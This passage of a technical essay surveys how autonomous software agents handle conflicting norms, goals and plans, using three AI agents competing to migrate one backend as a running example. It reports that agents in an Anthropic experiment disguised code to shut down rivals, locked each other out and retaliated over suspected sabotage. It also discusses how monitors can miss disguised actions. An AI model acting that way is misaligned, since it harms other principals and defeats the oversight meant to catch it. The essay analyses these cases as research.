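An agent takes on a commitment by making a promise, but a norm can bind an agent that never agreed to it. In *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017) define a norm by five parts: its type, the action that triggers it, the action it concerns, a deadline and a penalty. Once the triggering action is complete, an obligation requires the agent to carry out the other action before the deadline, and a prohibition requires it not to.

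They also assume that agents may do anything that no norm forbids, which is the opposite of the default in SI*. If no norm mentions lockouts, an agent may lock out its rivals under their default but not under that of SI*.

Suppose the Rust agent is subject to two norms:

- Obligation: replace the backend within 60 minutes of finishing the tests. The penalty is 20.
- Prohibition: do not replace the backend for 120 minutes after detecting a backup. The penalty is 50.

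The agent detects a backup at 13:30 and finishes its tests at 14:00. It must replace the backend by 15:00 but is not permitted to do so until 15:30, so it has to break one of the norms.

In the definitions that Shams and colleagues review, an obligation and a prohibition conflict if one requires and the other forbids the same action in overlapping periods. Two obligations conflict if they require incompatible actions in overlapping periods. Under the first definition, two norms can count as conflicting even when the agent can obey both. If the agent had detected the backup at 12:30, for example, the ban would have ended at 14:30. The periods would still have overlapped, but the agent could have obeyed both norms by acting between 14:30 and 15:00.

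A norm can also conflict with a goal. This may happen when an obligatory action undoes something the goal requires, or when a forbidden action would help achieve the goal.

Shams and colleagues do not make the agent identify these conflicts. It generates all the possible plans, including those that break norms, and chooses the one with the highest utility:

Utility of a plan = value of the goals achieved − penalties for the norms violated

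If the migration is worth 40, replacing the backend during the ban scores 40 − 50 = −10. Waiting until the ban ends breaks only the obligation and scores 40 − 20 = 20, so the agent waits.

This always produces a decision, but its quality depends on the values assigned to goals and penalties. In Shams and colleagues' earthquake scenario, running a hospital is worth 25 and requires a water supply. Once the agent detects poison in the water, it must stop distribution or incur a penalty of 10. If stopping the water would prevent the hospital from opening, breaking the norm would score 25 − 10 = 15 and obeying it would score 0, so the agent would open the hospital with poisoned water. The penalty would have to exceed 25 to prevent this.

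The calculation also does not account for who issued each norm. If the Rust principal raised the penalty for missing her deadline to 100, waiting would score −60 and her agent would break the ban. Engineers would need an authority check like the one in SI* before letting her set the penalty.

### Specifying the limits of an AI agent's autonomy

In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) argue that developers of AI agents often leave decisions about authority buried in prompts and software settings. They want engineers to write these decisions down as requirements in two documents.

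The first, the Agency Justification Record, explains why the task needs an agent at all. It has six criteria:

- The steps cannot be fixed in advance.
- The task involves ambiguous or unstructured information.
- The agent must act across several systems.
- People or software can check its progress.
- The team can limit the possible harm.
- The agent should beat a simpler method by a margin that the team sets beforehand.

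Some conditions rule out an agent even if it meets most of these criteria, for example if its actions are irreversible or if a fixed procedure already works well enough.

If the agent passes, engineers write an Agentic Delegation Policy. It covers the agent's purpose, authority, information and memory, coordination, assurance (such as monitoring and testing) and evolution (what happens when the model or its tools change). The purpose section must include conditions for stopping, because "keep trying" is also a decision about requirements. The authority section sorts actions into three tiers:

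| Tier | Rule | Possible entry for the Rust agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | The agent may act without review | Translate and test the code on a copy |
| Advisory | The agent may propose the action, but a person must approve it | Replace the running backend |
| Prohibited | The agent may never do it, whatever its instructions | Lock out other users |

Arora and colleagues consulted two senior practitioners, one from business software and one from healthcare, when developing the documents. They then completed the documents for two examples. A system that coordinates hospital discharges meets all six criteria, with a target of reducing delays by at least 20% over 90 patient episodes. A code-review agent fails four, so they recommend a simpler use of a language model. The researchers chose both the criteria and the examples, so the examples show how to complete the documents but not whether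 the documents prevent mistakes. They say the immediate next step is trials on real systems.

The three tiers are more useful for AI agents than the permissions in SI*, which an actor either has or lacks. But the coordination section mainly concerns agents within one system. In the migration example, each principal could write a sensible policy and allow her own agent to replace the backend. The three approvals would still clash unless the policies also identified one person with authority over the backend.

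### What remains hard about conflicting policies

In the summer of 2025, 36 researchers discussed problems of this kind at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. *Policy Modeling and Reasoning in Sociotechnical Systems* (De Vos, Fornara and colleagues, 2025) reports on the discussions and defines a policy as an explicit, machine-processable representation that guides the decisions of an autonomous party.

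They list conflict between policies from different jurisdictions among the open problems. Software can apply an order of precedence if someone has set one, but the three principals in the migration example may have no common superior to set it.

Another problem is deciding when an agent may deviate from a policy. A policy written for a computer can omit something that the informal rule it was based on allowed. For instance, a hospital's software might deny a doctor access to a record that she needs in an emergency. If she overrides it, the right response may be to change the policy rather than punish her. A monitor that compares actions with the written policy cannot distinguish this case from an ordinary violation.

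Revising norms or values is also hard. An agent may find that no course of action both complies with an organisation's norms and fits its principal's values. One working group suggests that either the norms or the agent's ranking of values could then change, but it does not say what should trigger the change or how to keep the system fit for its purpose.

Another group proposes "social agentic systems", in which AI agents represent norms explicitly, tell each other about them and negotiate exceptions. The Rust agent could then explain its deadline and ask the owner to shorten the ban. This is more promising than letting each agent calculate privately which norm it would lose less by breaking. But the agents would need to know which exceptions they have the authority to grant, or they might bargain away things that belong to their principals.

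### Can a record restrain an agent?

One objection to all these models is that an agent can ignore them. Under the rules of SI*, for example, an agent without permission does not fulfil a service, but an agent with administrator rights on a real server can replace the backend even if the model gives it no permission to do so.

The usual argument for recording permissions and commitments is that it makes violations detectable. With a record of permissions, a supervisor can check whether an agent was entitled to take each action in a log. Commitments allow similar checks. *Cupid* (Chopra and Singh, 2015) translates them into database queries that retrieve commitments by their current state, so a supervisor could list every commitment that an agent has broken.

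Giorgini and colleagues treat monitoring as a substitute for trust. An owner who does not trust an agent can still rely on it if she trusts whoever monitors it. If the agent passes the task to another agent, the monitor has to watch that one as well. Monitoring takes extra work, and the monitor often needs its own permission to access the protected data and could misuse that permission.

The reply is sound only as far as the monitor can detect what happened, and some of the agents in Anthropic's experiment disguised their code. Detection may also come too late, for example after an agent has deleted the only copy of a database. For actions like that, access controls that make the violation impossible are safer. Shams and colleagues call this regimentation and object that it takes away the agent's freedom to break a minor rule for an important reason, but that freedom is worth much less when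 nobody can undo the result.

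## How the plans of different agents interfere

Suppose the owner of the backend allows all three migration agents to test their versions on the live machine. Each agent only wants its test to happen at some point, so their goals are compatible, and both the logical and authority checks would pass. But if the Go agent stops the running program while the Rust agent is testing it, the Rust test fails. To predict this, an analyst needs the agents' plans, including the order of the steps, what each step requires and what it changes. Anthropic's agents had no written plans of this kind, so the migration example again only illustrates how these methods could be applied.

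### From a goal model to an agent program

An i* diagram can show that a task consists of stopping the old program, starting the new one and testing it, but it can't show that the steps must happen in that order. Several methods add such details by translating the diagram into an agent program or a formal description of such a program.

*Goal-Oriented Development of Self-Adaptive Systems* (Morandini, 2011) extends Tropos so that the agents and goals in the diagrams remain explicit in the running software. Its tools translate goals, refinements and dependencies into a BDI agent. The developer also specifies when each goal counts as achieved, what might fail and how the agent should recover. The running agent can therefore check whether its goals are satisfied. A Rust agent built this way could detect that its version was no longer in service, but could not determine why from its own goals.

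In *Modeling Mental States in Agent-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, Lapouchnian and Lespérance translate i* into CASL, a formal language that represents what each agent knows and wants. They object that earlier formal versions of i* turned goals into properties of the whole system. In CASL, each goal belongs to a particular agent, so two agents can have conflicting goals.

CASL defines knowledge by means of possible situations. Let K(a, s′, s) mean that agent a, in situation s, thinks it might be in situation s′. Then:

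Know(a, φ, s) is true if φ holds in every s′ for which K(a, s′, s).

If the Rust agent considers it possible that another agent is running a test and also possible that none is, it does not know whether a test is under way. CASL defines goals similarly, using the situations in which everything the agent wants is true.

To prepare a diagram for translation, the modeller states whether subtasks run in sequence, at the same time or as alternatives, and under what conditions. She uses the qualities to choose between alternatives, then removes the qualities because they are too imprecise for the formal language. She also weakens goals that cannot always be met. In Lapouchnian and Lespérance's example, the goal of scheduling a meeting becomes "the meeting is scheduled if possible", with a list of acceptable reasons for failure, such as having no date that suits everyone.

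A dependency becomes a request from one agent to another. The recipient adopts the requested goal unless it conflicts with a goal it already has. In the meeting example, every participant knows that a person can attend only one meeting a day, so a participant who has accepted one meeting rejects a second on the same day. The backend host in the migration example could follow the same rule. If it had agreed to keep the Rust version in service, it would reject the Go agent's request. The rejection would reveal the conflict before anyone stopped a program, but the rule would also favour whoever asked first.

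With a theorem prover, an analyst can check whether a CASL system can finish its work, whether an unsafe state can occur, whether the specification is consistent, and whether the agents know enough to carry out their plans. These proofs rely on the strong assumptions that messages always arrive, nobody sends false information, and every agent is aware of every action. The last assumption rules out the disguised code in Anthropic's experiment. Lapouchnian and Lespérance say that dropping this assumption is often useful, but that modelling what agents then fail to know is difficult.

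*Toward a Requirements-Driven Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Developing Trustworthy AI Agent Systems* (Banihashemi, Lespérance and Liaskos, July 2026) describes a more recent translation that includes language models. It translates models written in i+, an extension of iStar 2.0 that adds conditions, effects and triggers, into IndiGolog, a language for programs that can reason about their possible actions and gather information as they run.

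Their example is again a meeting scheduler. A conventional program, the organiser, decides whether to collect people's availability by email or by online poll. It delegates the emails to a language model, which has to return three lists for each participant: times they are available, times they prefer and times they could manage if necessary. A constraint solver can then choose the meeting time.

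An analyst can search the possible runs of such a system for one that breaks a safety rule. One of Banihashemi and colleagues' rules is that the system never tries to choose a time before it has heard from all the important participants. If the search finds a violation, the analyst can see the sequence of actions that led to it.

The model covers only the language model's input and the form of its output. If a participant writes "any day but Tuesday" and the language model lists Tuesday as available, the output still has the right form, and the organiser may schedule the meeting for Tuesday. Banihashemi and colleagues list the accuracy of language models among their open questions. They illustrate the approach with part of one model and report no experiment, so its practical value is uncertain.

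### How a BDI agent chooses what to do

A BDI agent repeats a short cycle. Morreale, Bonura and colleagues, in *Reasoning about Goals in BDI Agents*, describe the version in their PRACTIONIST framework:

1. The agent takes an event from a queue. The event may be something it has perceived, a change in its beliefs or a goal it has just committed to.
2. It finds the plans written for that type of event.
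3. It keeps those whose conditions it believes to be true, and chooses one.
4. It carries out the plan. If the plan fails, it tries an alternative.

Before committing to a goal, the agent checks whether it believes the goal is possible and compatible with the goals it is already pursuing. If the new goal is incompatible with an existing one, the agent adopts it only if the developer has marked it as preferable, and then drops the old one. These checks cover only the agent's own goals.

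By default, PRACTIONIST agents follow the usual BDI rule of keeping an intention until it succeeds or becomes impossible. *GROVE*, Leask's thesis on when BDI agents should revise their intentions, illustrates both cases with a Mars rover that collects rocks. The rover should give up on a rock that turns out to be the tip of a buried boulder. It should also drop its intention to put a rock in the collection bin if the rock accidentally falls in. Leask adds that an agent may also have reason to abandon an achievable intention for one it prefers.

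Under the default rule, two migration agents could restart their own versions indefinitely. Each would see that it could still get its version running, so neither would conclude that success was impossible. This resembles the turf wars in Anthropic's experiment but does not explain them, because the Claude agents did not run on a BDI platform.

A goal-plan tree shows the choices open to a BDI agent. Below each goal are plans, any one of which could achieve it, and below each plan are the actions and subgoals that must all succeed for the plan to succeed. *Intention-Aware Multiagent Scheduling* (Dann, Thangarajah and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a trip to the airport. The traveller can drive or take a taxi. The plan to drive involves walking to the car, getting in, driving to the airport and parking. Driving to the airport is a subgoal with two plans, a direct route that requires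 enough fuel and a route through a petrol station for when fuel is low.

Each action has effects and preconditions, which must hold immediately before the action. Software can use these conditions to detect interference between two trees. For example, if a second agent drives the car away while the traveller is walking towards it, the traveller can no longer get in, even though nobody wanted him to miss his flight.

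### When one plan undoes another

For the migration example, assume that the Rust agent and the Go agent each have one plan with three steps. If a step fails, the agent does not go back to an earlier one.

| Step | What must be true beforehand | What the step changes |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Nothing | No version is running |
| Start | No version is running | The agent's own version is running |
| Test | The agent's own version is running | The agent has tested its version |

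The order of the agents' steps decides whether both succeed.

| Turn | Interleaved order | Result | Consecutive order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rust agent stops the old program | Works | Rust agent stops the old program | Works |
| 2 | Rust agent starts Rust | Works | Rust agent starts Rust | Works |
| 3 | Go agent stops the running program | Works, but shuts down Rust | Rust agent tests Rust | Works |
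| 4 | Go agent starts Go | Works | Go agent stops the running program | Works |
| 5 | Rust agent tests Rust | Fails | Go agent starts Go | Works |
| 6 | Go agent tests Go | Works | Go agent tests Go | Works |

There are 20 ways to interleave the two plans. Both agents succeed in only two of these, when one agent completes its plan before the other begins. In the other 18, exactly one agent succeeds. If both agents first stop the service, for example, whichever agent starts its version first prevents the other from starting its own. But if each principal wants her version to stay in service, no ordering can satisfy both, because the goals contradict each other.

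BDI platforms have often left this problem to the programmer. In *A Formal Framework for Reasoning about Goal Interactions*, Winikoff called them "surprisingly naive" in how they handle interactions between goals. An earlier paper, *Detecting & Avoiding Interference Between Goals in Intelligent Agents* (Thangarajah, Padgham and Winikoff, 2003), is part of a line of work that uses summary information to address the problem.

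A summary lists the conditions and effects of a whole subtree and marks each as definite or possible. A condition or effect is definite if it occurs in every way of achieving the goal, and possible if it occurs in only some. Software can calculate the summaries before the agent runs and update them as the agent chooses its plans.

In the migration example, stopping the service is a definite effect of the Go agent's goal, because the only plan for that goal includes that step. If the developer adds a second plan that tests the Go version on a separate port without stopping anything, stopping the service becomes only a possible effect. It becomes definite again if the agent chooses the first plan, and disappears from the summary if the agent chooses the second.

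The software compares these summaries before the agent begins a new goal or subgoal. The comparison has three possible results, shown here for a Go agent about to start while the Rust test is running.

| Go agent's remaining plans | Comparison with the Rust test |
|---|---|
| Only the plan that stops the service | Definite interference |
| Either plan | Possible interference |
| Only the plan that uses a separate port | No interference |

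If the agent cannot proceed safely, it delays the goal. Here the Go agent would wait from when the Rust version starts until its test ends, because the Rust version has to keep running until then. This gives the consecutive order in the table of steps. Waiting whenever interference is possible is safe, but it wastes time if the Go agent would have chosen the separate port anyway.

Thangarajah and colleagues developed this method for a single agent with several goals, which can compare all the summaries itself. Separate agents have to share their summaries with one another or with a coordinator. According to *Theoretical and Experimental Results on the Goal-Plan Tree Problem* (Shaw, Farwer and Bordini, 2008), Clement and Durfee used summary information in this way to coordinate several agents. However, the summaries can grow exponentially with the number of goals and plans. Shaw and Bordini's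 alternative avoids summaries by turning the goal-plan tree into a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between points to show which steps can happen next.

### Changing a plan instead of delaying it

Waiting doesn't help when one plan uses up something that another needs. *Revising Conflicting Intention Sets in BDI Agents* (Shapiro, Sardina and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of an agent with $1,700 to spend on a laptop and a printer. The laptop it has chosen could cost up to $1,700 and the printer costs $300 to $500, so the agent can afford either one but perhaps not both.

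They propose three principles for revising such a set of intentions. The agent should prefer intentions that will succeed in a wider range of circumstances, keep as many of its goals as possible, and change its chosen plans as little as possible. If it could only drop intentions, it would give up either the laptop or the printer. But a Lenovo costs at most $1,000, so the agent can switch to one and buy both items for at most $1,500. It could also order a laptop online for up to $800, but the Lenovo changes less of the original plan because the agent still buys from the shop.

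The principles can conflict, and Shapiro and colleagues give priority to success in a wider range of circumstances. They acknowledge that either order of priority can give counterintuitive results. Their paper defines which revisions are acceptable but provides no software to find them.

In the migration example, the same reasoning would favour moving the Go test to a separate port over cancelling it. This reasoning is less suitable for deciding which goal to drop. An agent that gives up its printer still serves the same buyer, but when the goals belong to different principals, dropping one leaves its principal with nothing.

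### Choosing the next step by simulation

An agent with several intentions has to decide which to advance next. A simple scheduler takes one step from each intention in turn, or completes them in the order they arrived. Coverage-based scheduling instead advances the intention with the lowest coverage, which is the percentage of possible states of the world in which the agent has a usable plan for that intention. A change in the world is most likely to block the intention with the lowest coverage. If the Rust agent could write documentation at any time but test its version only while that version was running, it would run the test first.

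Yao and Logan developed a scheduler that uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that judges possible steps by simulating what might follow them. As Dann and colleagues describe it, the scheduler repeats four operations:

1. Selection: it follows the search tree built so far to a promising end point.
2. Expansion: it adds the states that could result from one more step.
3. Simulation: from one of these states, it chooses random executable steps until it has achieved every goal or can do nothing more.
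4. Back-propagation: it records the result at every point on the path that led there.

When it has used up its computing budget, the scheduler returns the next step with the best results.

Suppose a single agent has both the Rust plan and the Go plan, and has carried out the "stop" step of the Rust plan. It can now either start Rust or carry out the "stop" step of the Go plan, which would change nothing because the service is already down. If it starts Rust, half of the random continuations test Rust immediately, and both goals succeed. In the other half, the Go plan stops Rust before the test, and only the Go goal succeeds, so the average is 1.5 goals. If the agent carries out the Go plan's "stop" step first, neither plan has a "stop" step left, so whichever version starts first prevents the other from starting. The average is then 1 goal, so starting Rust is the better choice.

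A scheduler that always simulated the step with the best average so far might abandon a good step after a few unlucky results. To avoid this, the selection operation uses a score called UCB1, which adds a bonus for steps that it has rarely tried:

UCB1 = average payoff + c × √(2 ln N ÷ n)

N is the total number of simulations, n is the number that began with this step, and c controls the size of the bonus. Dann and colleagues set c to √2. After 20 simulations, the scores might be:

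| Next step | Simulations | Average payoff | Bonus | UCB1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start Rust | 16 | 1.5 | 0.87 | 2.37 |
| Carry out the Go plan's "stop" step | 4 | 1.0 | 1.73 | 2.73 |

The scheduler would next simulate the "stop" step, although its average is lower. After three more simulations of "stop", its score would fall to 2.34 and the score for starting Rust would rise to 2.39, so the search would return to starting Rust.

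Dann and colleagues report that Yao and Logan's scheduler outperformed most existing methods, including fixed-order, summary-information and coverage-based scheduling. Simulation probably has an advantage over summary information because it estimates how much each choice matters, whereas a summary only shows that two subtrees could interfere. But a random sample can miss a rare sequence of steps that leads to failure, so a good average does not prove that a step is safe.

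### Predicting the steps of other agents

A scheduler for one agent controls every step in its simulations. When another agent shares the environment, the scheduler also has to predict that agent's steps. Dann and colleagues extended Yao and Logan's method to do this. Their scheduler has a set of goal-plan trees for each agent and assumes that every agent tries to maximise its own payoff.

They calculate agent i's payoff by adding up what it gains or loses from the goals that each agent achieves:

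payoffᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ · Cⱼ

Cⱼ has a 1 for each goal that agent j has achieved and a 0 for each goal it has not. Pᵢⱼ lists how much agent i values agent j achieving each of those goals. A positive value means agent i wants agent j to succeed, zero means it is indifferent, and a negative value means it wants agent j to fail.

Dann and colleagues tested their scheduler in three settings with two agents. In all of them, an agent using the scheduler gained 1 for each of its own goals. For each of the other agent's goals, it gained 1 if the two were allies, gained nothing if the other agent was neutral, and lost 1 if the two were adversaries.

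These values lead to different choices in the migration example. Suppose the Rust agent has started its version but not tested it, and the Go agent, which has not begun its plan, moves next. The Go agent can achieve its own goal either by stopping the service now, which ruins the Rust test, or by passing for one turn and beginning after the test.

| Setting | Go agent's payoff if it stops the service now | Payoff if it waits | Better choice |
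|---|---|---|---|
| Allied | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Wait |
| Neutral | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | Neither |
| Adversarial | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | Stop the service |

The Go agent can therefore predict what the Rust agent will do and still disregard its goals. A neutral agent has no reason to wait, and an adversarial one can use the prediction to choose the most damaging moment to act. In a longer contest, each agent's best choice would also depend on how it expects the other to respond, which is a question for game theory.

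Dann and colleagues compared their scheduler with the single-agent methods above and with random scheduling. They report that it outperformed all of them in the allied, neutral and adversarial settings. They also considered cases in which the scheduler knew only some of the other agent's intentions.

This is good evidence that predicting another agent's steps can help, but the tests made prediction easier than it would be in the migration example. They had two agents instead of three, and the agents took turns. Dann and colleagues chose turn-taking to avoid having two agents change the same thing at once. On a real server, the Rust and Go agents could both see that nothing was running and try to start their versions at the same moment.

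Their scheduler also has to track the other agent's progress. It observes every change in the environment and records progress only when the change matches a step in its model of that agent. If the Go agent did something outside the model, such as cutting off another agent's access, the scheduler would observe the effect but keep predicting the Go agent's next step from the old plan.

### When the other agents' programs are unknown

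The most demanding assumption is that one agent has access to another's plans. *Multiagent Intention Progression with Blackbox Agents*, a later paper on the same problem, identifies this assumption in the 2020 scheduler. An agent without this access can assume that the others have programs similar to its own. This could work quite well for the migration agents, which are copies of one model with parallel tasks. The Rust agent could consider what it would do if its instructions specified Go instead of Rust. But it would first have to realise that another agent had such instructions, and in Anthropic's experiment the agents often suspected sabotage instead.

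The assumption is less convincing for agents from different developers. Dann, Yao and colleagues point out in *Multi-Agent Intention Progression with Reward Machines* that existing methods required either known programs or similar ones. A reward machine is a small diagram of the events an agent must bring about to complete a task, and their order. For example, it can specify that the Go agent must install a Go version and then test it, without specifying which commands the agent will use. This requires much less information than a full program, but somebody still has to know the task.

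*Multi-Agent Intention Recognition and Progression* presents a method that does not require an agent to know the other agents' current goals in advance. The agent infers those goals from the others' actions while pursuing its own, and uses them in its tree search. In tests across a range of scenarios, the method recognised goals quickly, even when the other agents were pursuing several at once.

Goal recognition addresses a problem that the migration agents had. When the Go agent stops the Rust version and installs a Go program, the installation suggests a competing migration, whereas a shutdown alone could equally be sabotage. But the Rust agent can infer this only if a competing migration is among the possible goals it considers. Even then, it does not know whether the Go agent would be willing to wait.

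### Agents without a plan library

Summary information and the original tree search both require a plan library, a set of plans with known steps, conditions and effects. BDI programmers write one as part of the program. A language-model agent usually has no plan library, because it composes its commands as it works. An analyst could reconstruct plans from its logs, but the agent might act differently next time. A tree based on the instruction "migrate the backend to Rust" would probably include compiling and testing code, but would be much less likely to include disguising code to shut down a rival, or holding a performance contest and conceding to the winner.

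A command's effects can also be unclear. "Run the deployment script" may stop the service, change a password and delete old files, depending on what the script contains. If an analyst omits one of these effects, two incompatible plans may look compatible when their summaries are compared.

Well before language-model agents, Lespérance and Lapouchnian recognised a similar limit in *On Using i∗ for Modeling Autonomy, Reasoning, and Planning in Adaptive Systems*. They argued that truly autonomous agents need models much less restrictive than the routines of i*. Their earlier translation into CASL did not cover planning either. They suggested treating some components as black boxes, with constraints on their behaviour and conditions that trigger their reasoning. This approach could limit a language-model agent's behaviour, but it would not supply the sequence of steps that the scheduling methods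 need.

Banihashemi and colleagues avoid the problem by not letting the language model choose the overall plan. In a migration system built this way, a conventional program would decide when to stop, start and test each version, and a language model would only translate the code. An analyst could then look for interference in the conventional program's steps. However, the system can use only strategies that somebody has already modelled. This suits a routine migration, but Arora and colleagues' first criterion for using an AI agent is that nobody can specify the steps in advance. The tasks that best justify an autonomous agent are therefore the hardest to check with these methods.

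## Treating dependencies as a game

A game needs less information about the agents than the scheduling methods do. An analyst specifies only each agent's options and how much it values each combination of choices. A game also models how an actor responds to what others do, which i* leaves out. An i* diagram can show that the Rust agent relies on the Go agent to leave its version in place, but not what the Go agent will do if the Rust agent locks it out.

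In game theory, a payoff is the value of an outcome to one actor. Suppose two of the migration agents each choose whether to block the other. If neither blocks, they compare their versions and each has an even chance of winning. If both block, the backend is down most of the time. In this invented example, each cell lists the Rust agent's payoff first and the Go agent's second.

| | Go agent leaves Rust alone | Go agent blocks Rust |
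|---|---|---|
| Rust agent leaves Go alone | 50, 50 | 0, 80 |
| Rust agent blocks Go | 80, 0 | 20, 20 |

The Rust agent gets more by blocking, whether the Go agent blocks (20 instead of 0) or not (80 instead of 50). The same is true for the Go agent, so both block and get 20, although they would each get 50 if neither blocked. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no actor can raise its payoff by changing only its own choice. "Neither blocks" is not an equilibrium, because either agent could switch to blocking and get 80.

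An equilibrium is a reliable prediction only if the payoffs are right and the actors choose according to them. The prediction also depends on whether the actors meet once or can respond to one another repeatedly, as Anthropic's agents could.

### From an i* diagram to a payoff

In *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, Pant and Yu (2025) translate i* dependencies into a game. Eric Yu also created i*. "Coopetition" means cooperating and competing at the same time, as Samsung does when it supplies parts for Apple's phones and also sells its own phones.

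They first calculate how far actor i depends on actor j. Each thing d that actor i needs has three values:

- w is its importance to actor i.
- Dep is 1 if actor i depends on actor j for it, and 0 otherwise.
- crit measures how hard actor j is to replace. It is 1 if j is the only provider and 1/n if there are n equally good ones.

The dependency score is then:

D = Σ(w × Dep × crit) ÷ Σw

Suppose an actor needs three things, with weights of 5, 3 and 2. The other actor is the only provider of the first and one of two providers of the second, and does not provide the third.

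D = (5 × 1 + 3 × ½ + 2 × 0) ÷ (5 + 3 + 2) = 0.65

The dependence score lies between 0 and 1, and two agents can depend on each other to different degrees. In one of Pant and Yu's examples, an app developer's dependence on a platform is 0.84, while the platform's dependence on that developer is 0.1.

Next, each actor chooses how much to invest, written a. For two actors, the total value they create is:

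V = f(a₁) + f(a₂) + γ × √(a₁ × a₂)

Here f is what an actor produces alone. Pant and Yu try a power function, a^0.75, and a logarithmic one, θ × ln(1 + a), where θ sets the scale. The last term is synergy, the extra value that exists only if both invest, and γ sets how much it is worth.

An actor's private payoff, π, equals its starting resources (e) minus its investment, plus what it produces alone and its share (α) of the synergy. The shares depend on bargaining power and add up to 1.

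πᵢ = eᵢ − aᵢ + f(aᵢ) + αᵢ × γ × √(a₁ × a₂)

Finally, each actor adds the other's private payoff to its own, multiplied by D:

Uᵢ = πᵢ + Dᵢⱼ × πⱼ

Pant and Yu insist that this last term represents self-interest, not altruism, because an actor that relies on another has a practical reason to want the other to succeed. This is the most doubtful step in the translation. A physician who relies on a laboratory needs its test results, and she gets them even if the laboratory makes no money on them. She might well prefer a lower price, which would reduce the laboratory's payoff. The assumption is more plausible if the laboratory would close unless it made money on the tests.

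### How dependence raises investment

Suppose two identical actors have the logarithmic function, θ = 20, γ = 1 and equal shares. In equilibrium, the last unit an actor invests brings in exactly its cost of 1. That unit adds 20 ÷ (1 + a) to what the actor produces alone. When both invest the same amount, it also adds 0.5 to the synergy, of which each actor receives half, or 0.25.

If D is 0, the actor counts only its own 0.25:

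20 ÷ (1 + a) + 0.25 = 1, so a ≈ 25.7

If D is 0.65, it also counts 65% of the 0.25 that goes to the other actor:

20 ÷ (1 + a) + 0.25 + 0.1625 = 1, so a ≈ 33.0

Mutual dependence therefore raises investment by about 29%, but only through the synergy. If γ is 0, one actor's investment does not affect the other's private payoff, so each actor invests 19 regardless of its value of D.

Pant and Yu report an experiment with γ = 0 in which raising D from 0 to 0.9 increased investment by 52% with the logarithmic function and 57% with the power function. Their published equations cannot produce this result. Either the experiment used other settings or the software differs from the equations.

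### The Samsung–Sony test

Pant and Yu tested the model on S-LCD, a joint venture in which Samsung and Sony made large display panels from 2004 to 2011. Sony relied on Samsung's factories and expertise, and Samsung relied on Sony's capital and guaranteed orders. Pant and Yu put Sony's dependence on Samsung at 0.86 and Samsung's on Sony at 0.64.

Pant and Yu ran over 22,000 simulated trials and scored the results by how well they matched the venture's history. The logarithmic version scored 58 out of 60 and the power version 46. The difference came mainly from the predicted rise in investment, which was 41% for the logarithmic version and 166% for the power version. Pant and Yu give the documented range as 15% to 50%.

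These scores are weaker evidence than they look. Pant and Yu set the scoring themselves and chose θ by comparing scores on this same case. They also give inconsistent limits for a realistic rise: 15% to 50%, 20% to 100%, and a penalty above 80%. Most of the trials vary the model's settings, so they show that the logarithmic version reliably beats the power version under this scoring, but not how well either would describe another venture.

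The comparison with history also hardly tests the dependency score. The 41% rise is measured from an investment of 19.0, the equilibrium without synergy. With the same logarithmic function and γ = 0.65, the published equations give a rise of about 20% even if both dependency scores are 0. This is also within the documented range, so a model without dependencies would have passed the criterion that separated the two versions.

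The most practical use of the model is to compare possible arrangements. Pant and Yu ask what would have happened if Sony had found a second panel supplier. Samsung would have been easier to replace, so Sony's dependence would have fallen from 0.86 to 0.61 and its share of the synergy would have grown. They report that Sony's investment would have risen from 22.9 to about 25.3, but solving their equations with their values shows it falling from about 27.4 to 26.1. Analysts should therefore redo the calculations before using the model to make a decision.

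### Responding to past behaviour

The 2025 model has only one round, so actors cannot reward or punish each other for earlier choices. A later report with the same main title, *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (Pant and Yu, 2026), adds repeated rounds and reciprocity, in which an actor cooperates more when its partner does.

In each round, an actor compares its partner's investment with the partner's average over the last k rounds. The difference, s, is positive if the partner is doing more than usual and negative if it is doing less. The actor's response is:

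T × (1 + ωD) × ρ₀ × D^η × tanh(κs)

T is the actor's trust in its partner, from 0 to 1. The tanh function stays between −1 and 1, which limits the response to extreme provocation. The other symbols are adjustable parameters: ρ₀ is the actor's general tendency to reciprocate, ω and η control how strongly dependence amplifies the response, and κ controls sensitivity to small changes.

Suppose D is 0.65, η is 1.5 and the other adjustable values are 1. If the partner invests one unit less than usual, the response is −0.53 when trust is 0.8 and −0.13 when trust is 0.2. Lower trust therefore weakens punishment as well as reward. Pant and Yu reasonably want to model wary people who ignore a friendly gesture. The formula is less suitable for the turf wars in Anthropic's experiment, where agents that suspected sabotage retaliated.

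The response term in an actor's utility contains the partner's investment but not the actor's own, so it adds the same amount to every option the actor has in that round and cannot change which option is best. Reciprocity could still influence the choice if the actor considered how its investment would affect its partner in later rounds, but the published procedure for finding an equilibrium optimises one round at a time.

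Pant and Yu tried 15,625 combinations of settings and report that the model met all six of their targets. Some targets were almost certain to be met, such as keeping tanh(κs) between −1 and 1, which is true of tanh by definition. Two others are more informative. Cooperation emerged in 97.5% of the combinations, and in 87.9% it recovered within 2k rounds of a single lapse. Pant and Yu also compared the model with the history of Apple's App Store from 2008 to 2024 and gave the model 43 points out of 51, again using their own scoring.

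### Rivals that gain from each other's failure

Pant and Yu did not apply their model to the migration example, so this test is an illustration. Neither D nor γ can be negative in their equations, so an increase in one actor's investment cannot lower the other's private payoff. In the migration example, however, the Go agent fails if the Rust agent succeeds. The model comes closest to this conflict when D and γ are 0, but each agent then invests 19 in its own version and both benefit, as if there were two backends.

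A negative γ would make joint investment harmful, and the equations would still work. But the harm would disappear if either agent invested nothing, whereas a single agent can lock the others out.

Adding the two agents' dependencies on each other from the i* diagram makes the result worse. Suppose their reliance on each other not to interfere gives both agents a D of 0.65. Each agent then adds 65% of its rival's payoff to its own. In the blocking game, the Rust agent's utilities become:

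| | Go agent leaves Rust alone | Go agent blocks Rust |
|---|---|---|
| Rust agent leaves Go alone | 50 + 32.5 = 82.5 | 0 + 52 = 52 |
| Rust agent blocks Go | 80 + 0 = 80 | 20 + 13 = 33 |

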